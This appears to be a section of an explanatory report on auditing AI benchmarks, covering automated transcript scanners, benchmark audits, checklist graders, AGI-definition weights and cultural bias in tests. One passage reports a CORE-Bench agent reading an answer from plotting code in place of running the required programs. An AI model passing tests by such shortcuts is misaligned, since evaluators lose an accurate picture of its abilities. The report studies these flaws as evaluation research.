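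Raters can also disagree because they have seen different evidence. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 40-item checklist for AI agents rather than for tests. One item is "a run cannot continue without limit". Language models rate each item from 0 to 3 using an agent's code and documentation, and fixed rules convert the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 "stripes".

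Naik and colleagues applied the list to 30 publicly available agents. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the models saw a different selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 did. Even 11 of 22 overstates how reliable the method is, because the results varied little. In the main results, 17 agents received one stripe, one received two, and the other 12 were undecided, so two random draws from those results would match nearly half the time.

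The judges all came from one model family, so they may have agreed partly because they made the same mistakes. Naik and colleagues, at the company Algen.AI, acknowledge that they have not yet validated the levels. Their result still suggests that anyone who audits a benchmark should record exactly which files the raters saw, because someone who reads only the published paper may reach a different verdict from someone who reads the code.

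### Automated audits

A full audit should also include the transcripts, the step-by-step records of agents' actions. These are often too long for people to read, since a single task can run to 100 million tokens (word fragments) or more. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to turn some of ABC's criteria into scanners, which instruct a language model to search transcripts for a particular fault.

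Mohl and colleagues set aside the reporting criteria and others that they could not judge from transcripts, and built four scanners to check for access to the correct answer, broken tools, tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about answer format. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran all four. Five people then graded 742 transcripts from the test set on a scale from 0 (no evidence of a fault) to 3 (a fault that affects whether agents pass). Mohl and colleagues counted grades of 2 and 3 as violations.

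The table compares the scanners with the human graders. Sensitivity is the share of human-confirmed violations that the scanner flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that the humans confirmed. The last column measures agreement across the whole 0–3 scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Fault | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Precision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
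| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Passing by guessing | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The results vary widely by fault and by model. A high agreement score can also be misleading. GPT-5.4 had one of the highest scores for unclear answer formats but missed about three-quarters of the violations. Some estimates are very uncertain because the humans confirmed only ten cases of broken tools in the sample they graded.

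The comparison may also favour the scanners. The human graders could see the scanners' output while they graded the test set, which could have biased their grades towards it. The graders disagreed with one another about what counted as a violation, and Mohl and colleagues warn against treating their grades as definitive.

Even so, the scanners found real faults in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research by running its code. One task asked an agent to run three programs and report the label of the orange line in the resulting graph. The agent never ran them, because it could read the label in the code that draws the graph. In another task the correct answer was "blue", and the benchmark marked "light blue" as wrong. Mohl and colleagues knew of no earlier report that agents could guess or look up answers in CORE-Bench.

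In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for problems in the instructions, software environment and marking. The model flagged a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major problems ranged from 13.2% in mathematics, where the answer is often a single number, to 42.2% in safety and alignment, where marking is more complicated.

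These percentages count flagged problems, some of which may not be real. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major problems, taken from 12 prominent benchmarks, and fully confirmed 73%. If that rate held everywhere, the share of tasks with a major problem would be closer to 19% than 26%. But the audit also misses problems. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work, had independently proposed fixes for a set of tasks, in which Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate problems. Their audit found 14 of them, even with access to transcripts of agents' attempts, which the main audit lacked. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be above or below 25.7%.

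Access to transcripts changed many verdicts. When Wang and colleagues audited benchmarks both with and without transcripts, the audits without them caught on average only 53% of the major problems found with them. This fits the lesson from the AgentStripes experiment that the evidence available to a rater matters as much as the choice of rater.

When Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if the faulty tasks had been failing good answers, or if the auditing model had simply flagged difficult tasks. They report a statistical test against the second explanation.

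### Checklists inside automatic graders

Evaluators also give checklists to language models that mark individual answers. The model might answer "Does the letter have approximately 250 words?" and several similar questions before giving an overall mark. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested whether checklists bring the marks closer to human judgement.

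Furuhashi and colleagues generated checklists in six ways and tried each with eight grading models. In one experiment the models chose the better of two answers, and in another they scored single answers from 1 to 5. Each model first judged every case ten times without a checklist. The researchers then compared never using a checklist, always using one, and using one only when the ten judgements varied.

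Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations when the models compared two answers, and in none when they scored single answers. In the comparison experiment, six of the eight models did worst without a checklist, so checklists often helped somewhat there. No single way of writing the checklists was best for every model. The grading models date from 2025 or earlier and most are small, so stronger graders might benefit either more or less than these did.

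In the experiment, Furuhashi and colleagues also looked for harmful checklist items, meaning those whose removal brought a small model's marks closer to the human marks. They read a sample of these apparently harmful items and judged more than 85% to be perfectly usable. One possible explanation is that the human marks were a poor standard, since the correlation between the human experts was only 0.353 on the easier half of the scoring data. A sensible item can look harmful if people did not consistently consider it when marking.

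A rubric therefore needs to be checked, ideally by people who do not know what the automatic grader decided. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in its benchmark of 300 agent tasks with 2,159 rubric items. Some items are mechanical, such as whether a file exists or whether the agent called the right tool. A language model grades others, such as the quality of a report. The mechanical items should produce the same result every time, though they can still be wrong if the task writer required the wrong file.

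Ye and colleagues had two senior PhD students independently check whether the opinion-based items captured what each task was meant to test, and whether the recorded evidence was enough to judge them. The students also graded a sample of items for comparison with the language model's grades. Ye and colleagues calculate that a language-model judge simpler than their full grading system missed 44% of safety violations, but this figure assumes that the full system was right. In a further study, the students reviewed 27 cases in which the full system reported a safety or robustness failure and the simpler judge did not. They did this without seeing the automatic grades, which is a fairer way to test the full system than comparing it with another automatic grader.

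### The regress objection

Auditing a benchmark with a checklist is itself a test, and it can be invalid for the same reasons as the benchmark. The audit therefore seems to need its own audit, and so on. If people could trust a test only after validating it with another trusted test, they could never trust any test.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, give concrete examples of audits that went wrong. They studied perturbation audits, in which the auditor edits test questions and watches the scores. Rewording a question should barely change a model's score, while changing its meaning should often change it a lot. They compared the two effects with a ratio:

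(change in score when the meaning changes) / (largest change in score when only the wording or format changes).

The ratio divides the score change from altering a question's meaning by the score change from rewording it, with the denominator set to at least 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. If changing the meaning moves the score by 0.10 and rewording moves it by 0.08, the ratio is 1.25, which suggests that the benchmark is only slightly more sensitive to meaning than to wording. Now suppose that a programming error stops the reworded questions from reaching the model. Rewording then appears to have no effect, so the denominator becomes 0.01 and the ratio jumps to 10, which makes the benchmark look excellent because of an error in the audit.

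Li and colleagues made an error of this type. Their program stored certain format changes where the scoring code did not read them. A check against an older part of the program suggested that only 0.2% of these edits on one benchmark and 1.8% on another had no effect, but none of them reached the scoring code on either benchmark. While fixing this, they introduced a new error that again made rewording appear to have exactly zero effect, and they noticed it only when they inspected the model's raw probabilities.

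Another of their examples is a fault of interpretation. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, and a fair model should give the same answer when the social group in a question changes. The ratio will therefore be low, which an auditor could easily mistake for a sign that the benchmark is bad.

Li and colleagues propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone treats its result as confirmed. None of their ten results, from two models on five benchmarks, passed all six. Two of the checks were still only proposals, so no result could have passed them, and the failures are not a finding about the benchmarks. The study used small models and 200 questions per benchmark. Li and colleagues do not present their list of errors as complete or claim that their findings carry over to other kinds of audit.

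Mohl and colleagues found that checklist audits have faults too. In a newer version of τ-bench, a simulated customer talks with the agent, and GPT-5.4 misclassified these ordinary conversations as leaks of information that the agent should not have had. The scanners also flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript for improper access to answers, probably because the purpose of those tasks is to find hidden information.

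The best reply to the regress objection is that people can often confirm a fault without relying on the checklist that led them to it. Anyone who doubts ABC can run a do-nothing agent on τ-bench and see that it scores 38%. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had not seen Wang and colleagues' audit when they decided to fix their tasks.

A checklist can be useful for this purpose even if most of its flags are wrong. Only about one in six of GPT-5.4's flags for broken tools was correct, but the figures in Mohl and colleagues' study imply that about 3% of all transcripts had this fault. A reader would therefore have to check about six flagged transcripts, on average, to find one case, compared with more than thirty chosen at random.

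The objection is much stronger against a clean result, because there is no fault to confirm. The auditor has to know what share of faults the method would have caught, which is one reason to plant known faults and count how many it finds. Mohl and colleagues give a calculation that assumes 5% of transcripts contain a violation and human graders catch 80% of those violations. Each transcript then has a 4% chance of revealing one, and the chance that 75 transcripts reveal none is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. So 75 clean transcripts are reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

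A scanner that catches half of the violations would need about 120 clean transcripts to support the same conclusion. Several of the scanners caught less than half. GPT-5.4 caught only a quarter of the unclear answer formats, and at that rate the conclusion would require nearly 240 clean transcripts and would cover only that one fault.

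## Are the items and their weights arbitrary?

Even when every test on a list is sound, people can object that the list itself is arbitrary. Another team, working just as carefully, might have chosen different domains and reported a different score. The complaint could be about any of four choices, all of which appear in the AGI definition:

- **Inclusion.** The definition has a domain for hearing but none for touch.
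- **Division.** Storing long-term memories and retrieving them are two domains, while deduction and induction share one.
- **Pass marks.** On each form of the induction puzzles, a system at the 89th percentile of human scores earns one point, and a system at the 90th earns two.
- **Weights.** Each domain is worth 10% of the total. Within domains, judging music is worth 1%, and so is planning.

A good reason for including an item may do nothing to justify its weight. Someone could convince us that a general intelligence needs some grasp of music without explaining why music should count as much as planning.

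The objection can be written as an argument:

1. Other lists are just as defensible for the same purpose.
2. Some of those lists give the same system a different verdict.
3. Therefore, the verdict reflects the choice of list and not the system.

The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. GPT-4 and GPT-5 received very different totals on the same list, so the system affects the result. At most, the premises show that the verdict depends on the list as well as the system. That would still be a serious problem for anyone who quotes the total as a fact about the system alone.

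### Are other lists just as defensible?

CHC theory also covers touch, smell and movement, but Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left physical abilities out. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, started from the same theory and made nearly the opposite choice. Their generality score has four cognitive domains (quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing, and language) and one for sensory and motor abilities. A system gets 0, 0.5 or 1 in each, and

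generality = ½ × (average of the four cognitive domains) + ½ × (sensory and motor score).

A system that fully covers the four cognitive domains but has no body scores 0.5. Memory has no domain of its own, because Da Pelo and colleagues expect a separate comparison with human performance to capture it. A system with no long-term memory would therefore lose no points on the generality score.

These two lists answer different questions. Da Pelo and colleagues ask whether an AI system could help explain how human minds work, and they cite evidence that the body is central to human cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether an AI's mental abilities match those of a well-educated adult. The objection depends on lists that are equally defensible for the *same* purpose, and the difference in purpose here can explain why only one includes the body.

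Purpose does not settle every case, however. The AGI definition's speed domain includes "pointer fluency", the speed and accuracy with which a system moves something like a virtual mouse. In a person, this is partly a skill of the hand. Someone had to decide that it belonged on a list of mental abilities, and a reasonable person could have decided otherwise. (The culture of the people who write a list can also influence such decisions.)

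Some versions of CHC theory treat long-term memory as one ability, and dividing it into two is harder to defend by appeal to the battery's purpose. Reporting storage and retrieval separately makes sense for AI systems, because GPT-5 scored 0 for storage and 40 for retrieval, and a single score of 20 would hide the difference. But that doesn't justify counting long-term memory twice, as equal weights do once it is split.

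The same thing would happen to the school if it averaged its marks. Recognising a mistake and finding it are two of its six items, so together they make up a third of the average. If the school merged them into one item, they would make up only a fifth, even though nobody had changed their mind about how much diagnosing mistakes matters.

The first premise therefore looks true of the weights and of how that division affects them. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this. They describe their weights as one of many possible configurations and say that others could be reasonable.

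### Do the lists disagree?

We can easily change GPT-5's total without testing it again, by changing the domains or their weights. If storage and retrieval become a single domain, leaving nine domains of equal weight, its score rises from 57% to 61.1%. If we add an eleventh domain for physical abilities to the original ten, the total would fall to 51.8%, because a chatbot without a body would presumably score 0 on it. If physical abilities made up half of the total, as they do in the score of Da Pelo and colleagues, GPT-5 would get 28.5%.

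Definitions of AGI that do not share a theory can disagree even more. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, on a psychometric profile like the ten domains, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence of how much human labour AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, and presents the exercise as a demonstration, which others still need to validate.

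Aguilera Briones also argues that such definitions measure different quantities. If so, their results need not conflict, just as a person can be both tall and light. But when people report these results under the same name, readers can't tell which quantity a headline like "AI has reached AGI" refers to.

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%. A weighted average of percentages can reach 100% only if every item with any weight is at 100%. Reweighting the domains can therefore change partial scores, but not which systems qualify as AGI, as long as no domain's weight falls to zero. Merging or splitting domains cannot change which systems qualify either, if the tests inside them stay the same. Anyone who thinks the full-score verdict is arbitrary has to challenge the included items or the pass marks.

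Weights matter for every score below 100%. If a regulator monitored systems that scored at least 60%, GPT-5 would fall below the threshold under the published scheme but would reach it if the regulator merged the two memory domains.

### Reynolds's case against equal weights

In the preprint *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that giving every ability equal weight is a strong claim that they all matter equally, rather than a neutral choice. He thinks the claim is false because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience.

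His argument relies on an idea from the philosophy of science, the *homeostatic property cluster*. This is a group of properties that tend to occur together because of causal mechanisms. Biological species are the standard example. Members of a species share many features of body and behaviour because they have common ancestors and breed with one another. A cluster has no sharp boundary, so an animal can lack a typical feature and still belong to its species.

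Reynolds thinks human intelligence is also a cluster. A person whose working memory suffers under stress may compensate by focusing their attention or relying on what they already know. If this is right, evaluators should look at whether a system's abilities last and support one another, as well as whether it has them on the day of the test. They should also give more weight to the abilities that do most to hold the cluster together.

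He distinguishes three ways an ability can be central. Other abilities may depend on it, as accumulated knowledge depends on memory storage. Damage to it may harm performance elsewhere, as weaker reasoning would harm mathematics and planning. Or improving it may make the whole system more stable. The best evidence would come from weakening one ability at a time and observing the others, but researchers cannot ethically do this to people.

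Reynolds therefore borrows from factor analysis. An ability's *g*-loading measures how closely it is associated with the general factor *g* in human test results. He combines these loadings with his own judgements about which abilities depend on which:

weight = λ × (share of *g*-loadings) + (1 − λ) × (share of structural importance).

Reynolds lets λ vary between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human test data always count for more than the structural judgements. He also offers an illustrative set of weights, but says other researchers could reasonably choose differently. He does not apply these weights to GPT-5. Each entry in the points columns is GPT-5's score multiplied by the corresponding weight.

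| Domain | GPT-5's score (%) | Equal weight (%) | Points | Reynolds's weight (%) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 11.7 |
| Reading and writing | 100 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 13.0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70 | 10 | 7 | 14 | 9.8 |
| Working memory | 40 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0.0 |
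| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Visual processing | 40 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 60 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Speed | 30 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **57** | **100** | **63.9** |

Reynolds's weights raise GPT-5's score by 6.9 points. This is odd, because his main complaint about equal weights is that they understate how serious it is to lack memory storage, and GPT-5 has none. But his weights give storage only 7%, so a zero there lowers the total by 7 points instead of 10. They also raise the combined weight of knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning from 40% to 52%, and GPT-5 averages 90 in those four domains.

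The two defects that Reynolds contrasts lower a system's score by almost the same amount. A system that was perfect except for having no storage would score 93%, and one that was perfect except for a zero on speed would score 94%. Reynolds says his approach rewards storage more than speed or auditory processing, but his illustrative weights count auditory processing more than storage. If the other nine weights kept their proportions, storage would need a weight of about 17%, more than he gives to reasoning, before GPT-5's total fell below the original 57%.

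The weight is low partly because Reynolds splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval, which get 7% each. Together they get 14%, the same as reasoning. Under equal weights, splitting a domain in two would double its total weight. Reynolds's weights keep long-term memory's share modest, but they leave its essential half with very little.

A *g*-loading does not measure whether an ability is necessary. A heartbeat is necessary for running, but it does not help predict who will win a race, because every runner has one. Similarly, nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so the loading is little help in judging a system that cannot. Reynolds argues that storage is important because of what depends on it, but he derives his weights mostly from correlations.

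Reynolds proposes another way to detect the defect, a durable learning index. An evaluator teaches a system new facts and procedures, then retests it in fresh sessions after one day, three days and a week. The index is the average share that the system retains. Reynolds combines it with two other indices, one for whether the system's pattern of strengths survives changes in test conditions and one for whether it corrects its errors over repeated attempts. The combined score is the cube root of their product, so a very low value on one index pulls it down sharply. A system with 0.9 on the other two indices and 0.2 on durable learning scores just under 0.55, and a system with no durable learning scores close to zero.

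One of Reynolds's example policies triggers extra monitoring only when a system has both a weighted score above 60% and a stability figure above 0.75. GPT-5's 63.9% would meet the first condition, but a system that retained nothing could not meet the second. The stability figure therefore reflects a memory defect that has little effect on the weighted score. Reynolds calls the thresholds illustrative and has not yet measured the indices on real systems.

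### Conventional choices and the conclusions that survive them

Some choices are conventional without being arbitrary. Many countries set the age of adulthood at 18. An age of 17 or 19 might have worked as well, but there are good reasons not to choose 5 or 40. A shared rule is also useful because everyone can apply it in the same way.

A similar defence applies to equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to prioritise breadth, and anyone can calculate the total and compare two systems by the same rule. This defence supports comparisons, such as the rise from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, but not the claim that GPT-5 is "57% of the way to AGI". That claim would require some reason to think that each domain accounts for a tenth of the distance.

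A convention is also less troubling when the conclusion does not depend on it. Sensitivity analysis checks this by changing uncertain choices and recalculating the result. Da Pelo and colleagues, for example, base half of their overall human-likeness score on how closely a system's mechanisms follow cognitive theory. They justify this weight by their purpose, but also recalculate the scores under other weights.

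Reynolds recommends publishing the equal-weight score alongside the range of scores from his formula as λ varies. He suggests that a gap of more than 10 points is a warning that the weights matter, and a gap of less than 5 means that equal weighting did little harm. With his illustrative weights, the gap is 6.9 points for GPT-5 and 2.8 for GPT-4, whose score rises from 27% to 29.8%.

But varying λ changes only the mix of *g*-loadings and structural judgements, so it would not reveal a problem that affects both. Readers also cannot calculate the range for GPT-5 themselves, because Reynolds publishes the blended weights without the two sets of numbers behind them.

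A broader test lets every domain's weight vary between 5% and 15%, as long as the weights still add up to 100%. GPT-5's total could then range from 43.5% to 70.5%. A critic could reasonably choose weights that put it below 50%, so the claim that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI depends on which weights are chosen.

The claim that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4 on this battery still holds when the weights change. With the weights that suit it best, GPT-4 reaches only 38.5%, which is less than GPT-5 gets with the weights that suit it worst. No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in all ten domains. The finding that GPT-5 has no memory storage also holds, because it is a score for one domain and does not depend on the weights.

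Sensitivity analysis covers only the alternatives someone thinks to try. The school could reweight its six items in a thousand ways and find that its favourite assistant passes every time, without ever checking whether the assistant withdraws its help as students improve.

### What correlations can show about the division into items

Test results can also provide evidence for or against a division. Kearns (2025) explains two requirements from psychology in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same ability should correlate, so a model that does unusually well on one mathematics benchmark should also do well on others. *Discriminant validity* means that those tests should correlate less with tests of different abilities. If a mathematics benchmark correlated as strongly with a geography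 quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, the scores would give us no reason to treat mathematics as a separate ability, because the mathematics benchmarks might just measure a general skill at benchmarks.

The ten domains come from patterns in human scores, and the same patterns may not appear in AI systems. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac sorted benchmark tasks into abilities from CHC theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and examined the scores of 591 language models. They found that this division did not fit the scores acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had one factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge combined, and a general factor that influenced every test and accounted for 65.6% of the variation. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. Correlations this high support convergent validity but make it hard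 to establish discriminant validity, which requires showing that tests of different abilities measure different things.

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected model size. Language models with more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, tend to do better at almost everything, and humans have no equivalent. He analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult text puzzles. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64 and fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for size, so size explained some of the overlap, but much of it remained.

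A standard factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. When Kearns included model size and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score instead of a straight line, three main factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He concludes that the original factor was a stand-in for model size.

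Another of his results suggests that the shape of the curve, rather than the information about size, broke up the dominant factor. When he used the S-shaped relationship without including size, the three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size included. This matters for the arbitrariness objection because a purely statistical choice can change how many abilities researchers find. Correlations can constrain a list, but researchers still have to use judgement.

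The thesis also cannot test most of the AGI definition's divisions, because all 19 tasks are multiple-choice text questions and none requires a system to listen to audio or remember anything from an earlier session. Kearns doubts that a collection of AI models is a population in the statistical sense, partly because companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed most of them to reduce redundancy, while Kearns kept nearly every model with complete results.

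Two abilities can be strongly correlated across models because bigger models are better at both, but a user may still need a checklist that tests each one. An employer who wants an assistant to do sums and write letters should still test both, even though models that are good at one are usually good at the other.

Kearns warns against transferring CHC theory to language models wholesale, and the warning applies to Reynolds's weights as much as to the ten domains. GPT-5's results show why. A person who had never been able to form lasting memories could hardly have learned calculus, but GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for storage. It learned its mathematics in training, before anyone tested whether it could retain something new. People's knowledge depends on an ability to store memories that normally continues throughout life, but a model like GPT-5 can have knowledge without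 that continuing ability.

Reynolds accepts that evidence from AI systems should eventually replace his human data. He suggests weakening one component, for example by limiting how many steps a system can reason through, and measuring the damage to the others. He also predicts that, among models that reason equally well at first, those with poor durable learning will do worse on new multi-step problems after a three-day delay.

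This prediction looks doubtful for models whose parameters stay fixed after training. A fresh session on Thursday starts from the same model as a fresh session on Monday, so nothing obvious would make its reasoning worse. Reynolds says that if such models keep reasoning just as well, his account is wrong about how reasoning depends on durable learning. In that case, storage might still deserve a high weight, but the argument would have to rest on what people need a system to remember.

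## Items that fit one culture or language

A checklist item can depend on a particular culture, for example by requiring local knowledge. If a school tests its AI assistant with word problems about cricket averages, the assistant must know how cricket scoring works to find a student's mistake.

An item may also require behaviour that people value more in some places than in others. One school might want a tutor to tell students plainly that they are wrong, while teachers elsewhere might prefer a tutor who hints at the mistake and spares the student embarrassment. An assistant that hints would fail an item written for the first school, even if it could easily be blunt.

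The test's format may also be familiar to only some of the people or systems taking it. A student who has never seen a multiple-choice sheet may lose marks on algebra questions they know how to solve.

An evaluator can replace cricket with another topic and give students practice with answer sheets, but rewording an item won't settle how direct a good tutor should be.

### English and American items in the AGI definition

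The AGI definition gives 3% of its total to English usage, which covers grammar, punctuation, capitalisation and spelling. A system that worked only in Japanese could not earn these marks, so even if it were perfect at everything else, it would score 97% and miss the 100% required to count as AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the stated standard of a well-educated adult, since many well-educated adults cannot proofread a page of English.

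American history is easier to avoid because it is one of four history subjects, along with European, world and art history, and top grades in any two earn full marks. The sample questions also cover non-Western topics, including the Ottoman Empire and the Benin Bronzes. But all four subjects use Advanced Placement exams, so a system that skips American history still has to do well on exams written for American schools.

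Current affairs is worth 1%, and one sample question is "Who is the current president of the United States of America?" Evaluators leave search tools on for this part, so a system from anywhere could look up the answer. The American influence is in the choice of topics, which also include the US economy and Microsoft's market value. Popular culture is worth another 1%. In one sample question, the system hears the opening of "White Christmas" and must give the next word. Another is whether a piece of music is one that "most people in the country have heard", without naming the country.

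Hendrycks and colleagues label their culture examples "US-centric". They also list as a limitation that the definition's examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and they suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures. Another evaluator could replace the examples without changing the list, but replacing English usage would change the list, because the item itself names the language.

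These items make little difference to GPT-5's score. It earned all three points for English usage and one of the two for culture. If those five points were removed from the test, it would score 53 out of 95, or 55.8% instead of 57%. The items matter much more to a developer whose system works in another language.

Reynolds suggests that a battery with many culturally specific facts might give general knowledge less weight, to avoid penalising systems trained on different text. In this case, the change would not reduce the weight of English usage, which belongs to the reading and writing domain, but it would make physics and chemistry count for less.

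### The Kpelle studies

Psychologists faced similar problems when they took American tests to other countries. *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971) describes a well-known example, the research among the Kpelle of Liberia. Several of the studies used the same twenty everyday objects, five each of foods, tools, items of clothing and household utensils, including a potato, a hoe, a shirt and a pot. Psychology Rocks' teaching text *Cross cultural memory* (2016) lists all twenty.

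Cole and colleagues did not want to impose American categories. They point out that an "Anglo" child who classed an eagle as a land animal would be wrong by the standards of his own culture, but an Osage child would not. So their Kpelle colleague John Kellemu worked out a classification with village elders, using questions such as "Banana is a what?" A banana belonged to two categories. It was a "town thing" because it was food, and a "forest thing" because it grew on a tree in the forest.

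The team worried that Kellemu's sixteen years of Western education had shaped the results, so they tried a second method. People made up sentences and said which nouns could sensibly replace one another, which produced broadly the same classes. The researchers also checked that participants knew the twenty objects and, according to Psychology Rocks, that they readily separated them into the four groups.

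In the first memory experiment, a researcher read out the twenty names and asked participants to repeat as many as they could, in any order. The researcher did this five times, changing the order each time and never putting two names from the same category together. American high-school and college students tend to regroup such a list, recalling the foods together and then the tools. The Kpelle participants showed no such grouping, averaging −0.13 on a measure where zero means chance. They recalled 7.0 names on the first attempt and 8.8 on the fifth, a smaller gain than the researchers expected from earlier American results.

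Cole and colleagues then changed how they presented the list to children aged ten to fourteen. When they presented the objects by category, with all the foods together and then all the tools, the children grouped their recall by category well above chance from the start. When the categories were mixed, grouping stayed close to chance, beginning to rise only towards the end. The children recalled only slightly more objects when the list was sorted, so the order mainly affected how they organised what they remembered. A researcher who had stopped after the first experiment might have concluded that the Kpelle do not use categories to organise their memories.

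In Scribner's (1974) *Developmental Aspects of Categorized Recall in a West African Society*, participants sorted material and later recalled it. Those with more exposure to school and modern life preferred to sort by category, while other groups organised the material differently. All of them used their own groupings to order what they recalled. A scorer who looked only for category groupings, such as foods with foods and tools with tools, would have missed much of this organisation.

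People often retell this research as an anecdote. *How Would a Fool Do It?* (Shields, 2008) quotes the journalist Malcolm Gladwell's version, in which researchers asked Kpelle men to sort food, tools, containers and clothing into categories. The men instead paired objects by use, such as a potato with the knife that cuts it, and said that a wise man would do it this way. When the researchers asked how a fool would do it, the men immediately produced the expected categories.

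Joseph Glick, a member of the research team, told the story in a 1975 book chapter. In his version, the knife goes with an orange and the potato with a hoe. He presented it as an anecdote and didn't report how many people responded this way. It is also a poor summary of the research, because the team's preliminary work had found that, without any mention of fools, participants readily sorted the objects into the four groups.

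Still, the anecdote illustrates locally valued behaviour well. Pairing a knife with an orange and grouping the knife with other tools are both sensible, so someone who can do both has to decide which one the tester wants.

The team also studied inference with an apparatus borrowed from American experiments, which Cole and colleagues describe as "completely alien to Kpelle experience". A child who fails with such a device may have trouble with the inference or with the device. Cole and Scribner (1974) likewise argue in *Culture and Thought* that we cannot draw conclusions about people's reasoning from their answers to logic problems until we know how they understood the task.

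Familiar material can reverse the result. Cole and colleagues recount that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked a Swazi cowherd about the previous year's cattle sales. The man remembered them almost perfectly, though he had played only a minor part in them. In Nigeria, the anthropologist Laura Bohannan dismayed her hosts by failing to remember plant names that every ten-year-old in the village knew. She would have scored below those children on a memory test based on local plants.

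### Differential item functioning

Test developers use statistics to find questions that may favour one group. A question shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Developers usually estimate ability from performance on the rest of the test.

Suppose that 80% of one group and 50% of another group with the same ability answer a question correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 80 to 20, or 4, in the first group and 50 to 50, or 1, in the second, so the odds ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Under a common rule of thumb from ETS, an American testing company, a ratio above about 1.9 is large if chance is an unlikely explanation.

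The matching is essential. The table shows a made-up question with the same overall results, 80% and 50%, but no differential functioning.

| Score on the rest of the test | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 students, 90% correct | 20 students, 90% correct |
| Low | 20 students, 40% correct | 80 students, 40% correct |
| **All students** | **100 students, 80% correct** | **100 students, 50% correct** |

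High scorers do equally well on the item in both countries, and so do low scorers. Country A has a better overall result only because more of its students are high scorers. The odds ratio is 4 if we ignore ability but 1 within each score band.

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one estimate:

odds ratio = Σ(*a* × *d* / *n*) / Σ(*b* × *c* / *n*).

In each band, *a* and *b* are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the first group, *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers for the second group, and *n* is the total number of people. The method gives exactly 1 for the table.

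For AI, the two groups could be results from the English and Swahili versions of a test. An evaluator could give both versions to a hundred models, then, for each question, compare English and Swahili results that have similar scores on the other questions. Comparing each model's English result with its own Swahili result would not be enough, because a model may be worse at everything in Swahili. Matching results by score shows whether a question is harder in Swahili than that general weakness would explain.

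The groups could also be models trained mainly on English text and models trained mainly on Chinese text. If the two groups score equally well overall but differ on a question about a Thanksgiving dinner, the question probably depends on knowledge that is more common in English text.

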